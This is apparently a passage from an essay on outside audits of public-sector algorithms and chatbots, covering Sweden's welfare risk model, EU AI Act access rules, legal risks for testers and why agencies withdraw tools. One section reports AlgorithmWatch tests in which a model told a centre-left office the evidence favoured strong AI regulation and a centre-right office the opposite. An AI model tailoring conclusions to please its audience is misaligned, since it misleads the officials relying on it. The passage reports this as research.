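The reporters also obtained the agency's procedure for checking that its models treat groups equally, but not the results of any check. A group fails the first step if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of a random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men were 44% of the random sample, so the model could select about 3.5 women for every man, with men just over 22% of those selected, and still pass this step. When the reporters applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only the result for people with degrees failed the first step, and every group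 passed the second. The public learns very little from even a true report that a model passed an internal fairness test unless the agency also releases the test's rules.

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse had the model file but not the results of investigations broken down by group. In Sweden, it had those results but neither the model nor a list of its inputs, so it couldn't work out why the model selected so many women.

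### Tools that only staff use

A reporter can type questions into a public chatbot, but not into one on a civil servant's computer. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways outsiders have worked around this lack of access. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers had home care nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change their care. In Spain, a non-profit phoned women whom the police had assessed with a tool that predicts domestic violence. Both methods relied on people who knew what information had gone into the assessments.

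When an official asks a chatbot to summarise a policy, no member of the public takes part, and those affected may never find out. The research group AlgorithmWatch examined such use in Germany, Switzerland and Britain in 2026. Its *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that the magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through an information request. There were only seven questions, including one about which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious", which in British law can cover requests that would take too much work to answer.

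AlgorithmWatch asked the German digital ministry for the chatbot prompts of its minister, Karsten Wildberger. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. But Wildberger had told *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts this as private use, but then an information request won't obtain some of the most influential conversations.

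The tools also change quickly. Redbox, a chatbot for British civil servants, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, and by October the government was winding it down. A reporter who waits a year for documents may receive a description of a tool no longer in use.

AlgorithmWatch had no real prompts, so it wrote its own and ran them through commercial models. In one test, a model wrote that the evidence favoured strong AI regulation when replying to a centre-left politician's office, and the opposite when replying to a centre-right one. The two emails also expressed different worries about regulation, which may have caused some or all of the difference.

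A second test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the source was a university economics institute and 0.58 when it was a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. Many people would find such an argument more convincing from an opponent, but the model's output described the attribution to the foundation as doubtful. AlgorithmWatch presents these as small-scale examples and doesn't estimate how often they occur. They show that a model can mislead an official who words a question in a certain way, but not whether any official has used such wording.

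### What the EU's AI Act offers

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing and in decisions about public benefits. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act to postpone those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design before then. A city that introduced a welfare model this year could therefore have almost four years to comply.

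Under the amended Article 77 of the EU AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request documents about a system from the regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator must obtain them from the developer or the agency where necessary. The EU's AI Office may also appoint independent outside auditors, but only to help it supervise the systems it is responsible for, mainly those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Reporters and campaigners have neither power. They can complain to the regulator, as anyone can, and a person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation.

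Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, criticised the original Act for giving researchers and civil society no access to data. They contrasted it with the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, which lets vetted researchers obtain data from the largest companies. The 2026 amendment did not change this. Under these laws, a university team may therefore be able to obtain data about a social network's recommendations but not about a welfare office's risk scores.

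Outsiders can use a public database of high-risk systems. Developers must also register any system that falls into a high-risk category but that they have decided poses no significant risk. The law firm Cooley notes that the European Commission had proposed dropping this second requirement. Lawmakers kept it but removed the short summary of the developer's reasons, the part of the entry an outside critic would most want to check.

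The Swedish case suggests that reporters could get documents indirectly. If an equality body obtains documents under Article 77, a reporter could request them from that body under national law. The body may well refuse, because the Act imposes confidentiality rules on authorities that receive such material.

### Legal risks for testers

Someone who types a few dozen questions into a city's chatbot runs little legal risk. The risk grows when testers automate their questions, create fake accounts or fill out official forms with invented people's details. A website's terms of service may forbid all three. A false benefit application could also count as fraud, even if the tester never meant to take the money.

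Computer misuse laws are another worry because they make unauthorised access a crime, and it isn't always clear what counts as unauthorised. In the United States, researchers who wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test for discrimination challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service wouldn't by itself violate the law. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. These decisions make prosecution less likely, but a company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract.

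Pressure can work without a lawsuit. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram, which the group abandoned under pressure from the platform's owner.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one for commercial AI in 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Audit schemes in other fields offer a precedent because, according to Raji and colleagues, they can give auditors legal immunity.

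A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told them not to charge people for good-faith security research, but checking a benefits tool for sex bias may not count as security research. An agency that runs a chatbot could write permission into its terms, allowing invented identities and automated questions up to a daily limit but banning attempts to reach other people's data. It shouldn't require testers to announce each test in advance. This safe harbour would protect people who test public chatbots, but it wouldn't help reporters get records.

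### The argument over access

The Swedish results show why investigators want access to more than outcomes. The model may have selected women because it used sex directly, or because it used something like part-time work. Each case would need a different remedy, and an outsider who can't see the inputs can't recommend one.

Investigators also want individual records, because separate tables can hide the worst-affected group. The ISF data came in five versions, each broken down by one trait, and the reporters couldn't link them. Suppose 60% of the people a model wrongly flags are women and 40% have a foreign background. Women with a foreign background could make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of those wrongly flagged, and the separate tables wouldn't show the actual share. An agency could publish a combined table, but outsiders would have to know which combinations to ask for.

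Zaccour and colleagues argue that poor access also exposes auditors to attacks on their methods, and give the COMPAS dispute as an example. I think this is only partly right. Full access would have settled how much education and employment affected the scores, but not which measure of fairness mattered.

Privacy is the most serious objection to releasing individual records. A file with someone's age, income, birthplace and benefit history may identify them even without a name. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. It works well for large groups. If the noise is typically about three people, it makes no practical difference to a count of 800 wrong flags among 2,000 people, but it could turn 8 wrong flags among 20 people into 5 or 11. Another remedy is to release synthetic data, which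 consists of artificial records with similar statistics, but this can leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities. Both methods therefore tend to be least reliable for the groups that auditors worry about most.

A secure data room avoids much of this problem. The auditor analyses the real records on a computer that the agency or a statistics office controls, and can take away only results that staff have checked for privacy. Statistics offices already give approved researchers access to sensitive records this way. A data room would have been an improvement in Amsterdam, where officials ran the tests for the reporters, because the reporters could have followed up a surprising result themselves. The agency would still decide which records went into the room, so an auditor would need a way to check that they were complete.

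The Swedish agency's main objection was that disclosure would help people game the system. This has some merit when people can change or hide something the model uses, such as a fridge in Kenya. But nobody can avoid an investigation by learning that the model over-selects people born abroad. The agency declined to explain how releasing results broken down by such traits would help a fraudster, and the ISF had already published some of those results.

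The agency justified both the model and the secrecy with an estimate of fraud that also deserved more scrutiny. It put intentional fraud in this one benefit at 800 million kronor (about €69 million) a year. Caseworkers had checked a random sample of applications for days paid in error, without establishing whether anyone had lied, and the agency counted two or more wrong days as fraud. On that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cutoff of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%. The agency refused to justify the two-day cutoff, saying that doing so would also help fraudsters.

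Security and commercial secrecy raise a similar problem. A chatbot's hidden instructions could help someone get past its safeguards, and a supplier may not want competitors to see its code. These are reasons not to publish the material, but an agency can still show it to an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality. The Digital Services Act gives access to vetted researchers, and Hartmann and colleagues want to extend this to campaign groups and investigative journalists. The agency under audit certainly shouldn't decide who gets access, because it may want to keep critics out. A senior Swedish official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" in an email and accidentally copied in a Lighthouse reporter.

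Access also costs money, since staff have to find the records, remove names and answer questions. For a small council with one modest tool, a full audit might cost more than the tool is worth. Cost is a weak objection when the data has already been compiled, as it had been for the dataset the Swedish agency refused to release. A sensible rule would require agencies to keep test results by group for any system that can cut someone's income or trigger an investigation, and to open the individual records when those results look bad.

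### How outside findings lead to withdrawal

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms in at least one place. The campaigns tended to go through the same stages, though not always in order: people discovered the system or its harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who then decided whether to repair the algorithm, drop it or do nothing.

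Most owners who stopped using an algorithm did so by choice. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to stop using a tool that screened reports of child abuse, although the project had been running for four years. A US senator had contacted the department immediately after the story. Court cases often took several years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

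The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for outside audits, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases that already had a campaign and plenty of public documents, so audits that everyone ignored were unlikely to be included. The sample also mixes government systems with commercial ones such as Twitter's photo-cropping tool, and a company can drop a feature more easily than a welfare agency can replace its procedures. In the study, widely publicised criticism got faster responses, but the worst failures may also attract the most publicity, so severity may explain some of the speed. The evidence on system owners' motives comes from public sources, and few owners explained their decisions.

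In Sweden, two bodies published findings from the same data, which allows a rough comparison. The ISF reported unequal treatment in 2018, but the agency rejected its conclusions and kept using the model. Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their analysis in November 2024. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, and its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. The agency stopped using the model that summer, about eight months after the story. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the AI Act, and that it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The new data may be a real reason, but the timing suggests that the publicity and the inspection also mattered.

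Withdrawing an algorithm rarely helps the people it has already harmed. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the owners didn't revisit past decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. In Sweden, IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the official inquiry in November because the agency under investigation no longer used the model, without deciding whether the model had been lawful.
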